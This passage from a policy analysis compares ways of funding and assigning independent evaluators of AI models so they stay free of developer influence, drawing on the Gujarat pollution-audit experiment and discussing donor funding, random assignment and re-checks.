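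A government evaluator also needs someone to act on its findings. Duflo and colleagues tested more frequent government inspections alongside their changes to private audits. According to the companion report's preliminary analysis, the regulator cited more violations after inspections rose from about two to four a year, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. A government team that found a dangerous flaw in an AI model but had no power to delay the model's release might have the same problem.

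### Evaluators that refuse fees

Donations free an evaluator from needing a developer's fees but not its access, and donors have interests of their own.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that donors could give to a common fund. This would make it harder for a donor to reward a particular evaluator for a finding. Grants that run for several years, whatever the evaluator reports, would also help.

Donations seem most useful for evaluations that no developer would commission. For models that anyone can download, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR tested, donor funding can remove nearly all of the developer's influence. It can remove much less when the model is unreleased and runs on the developer's own computers.

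### The options compared

| Option | Who pays | Who selects | Remaining conflict of interest | Disclosure still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Hope of more work and access | Fees, other business and redactions |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers jointly | Fund | Contributors can leave or gain control of the fund | Each contributor's share and the fund's managers |
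| Licensed IVO, chosen by the developer | Developer | Developer | IVOs may compete by leniency | Fees and any IVOs the developer has dropped |
| Licensed IVO, assigned | Developers, through compulsory fees | Fund administrator | Jobs, friendships and shared beliefs | Staff ties and reasons for the selection |
| Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Little reason to prevent losses the policy doesn't cover | Policy limits and exclusions |
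| Government evaluator | Taxpayers or compulsory fees | Government | Political pressure, and dependence on access if it is voluntary | Staff ties and any political instructions |
| Donor-funded evaluator | Donors | Evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors' interests and dependence on access | Large donors, amounts and their stakes in AI companies |

An assigned IVO or a government evaluator with legal rights of access would reduce the developer's control the most. Developers could still pay for the work in both cases, which suggests that taking away their choice of evaluator matters more than changing who pays. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this because it changed both at once.

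### Why random assignment is harder in AI

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more of them wanted the new assignments than the researchers could use. The firms all did much the same job, so almost any certified firm could replace another.

AI evaluators are much less interchangeable. Suppose a fund listed 30 evaluators, six of which could test for biological risk. If only three of those six had computers secure enough to handle an unreleased model, and one of the three was negotiating a contract with the developer, two would be left. The developer would know that one of them would be chosen and could hint at future work to both.

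Changing evaluators every year would also mean repeating the security checks and introducing each new evaluator to the developer's systems. *Key Institutional Considerations* would have the licensing body, or a contractor it trusts, carry out the security checks. One check could then presumably serve several developers.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where they need time to learn about a client. An AI evaluator might be assigned to a developer for three years, and the developer couldn't dismiss it during that time or choose its successor. The evaluator's staff would probably become friendlier with the developer's staff, but the developer couldn't reward them by renewing the contract.

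Random re-checks would need fewer specialists. If six developers each commissioned ten evaluations a year, re-checking 20% would mean repeating 12 of the 60. Each developer could keep its usual evaluator, but the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which evaluations a second team would repeat. Duflo and colleagues caution that re-checks alone would be a weak incentive, since a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again. An evaluator that repeatedly failed re-checks would need to face a serious penalty, such as losing its licence.

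Random assignment and re-checks also need a law that makes developers cooperate and a regulator that enforces it. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit report, even though the regulator could close a plant for not submitting one.
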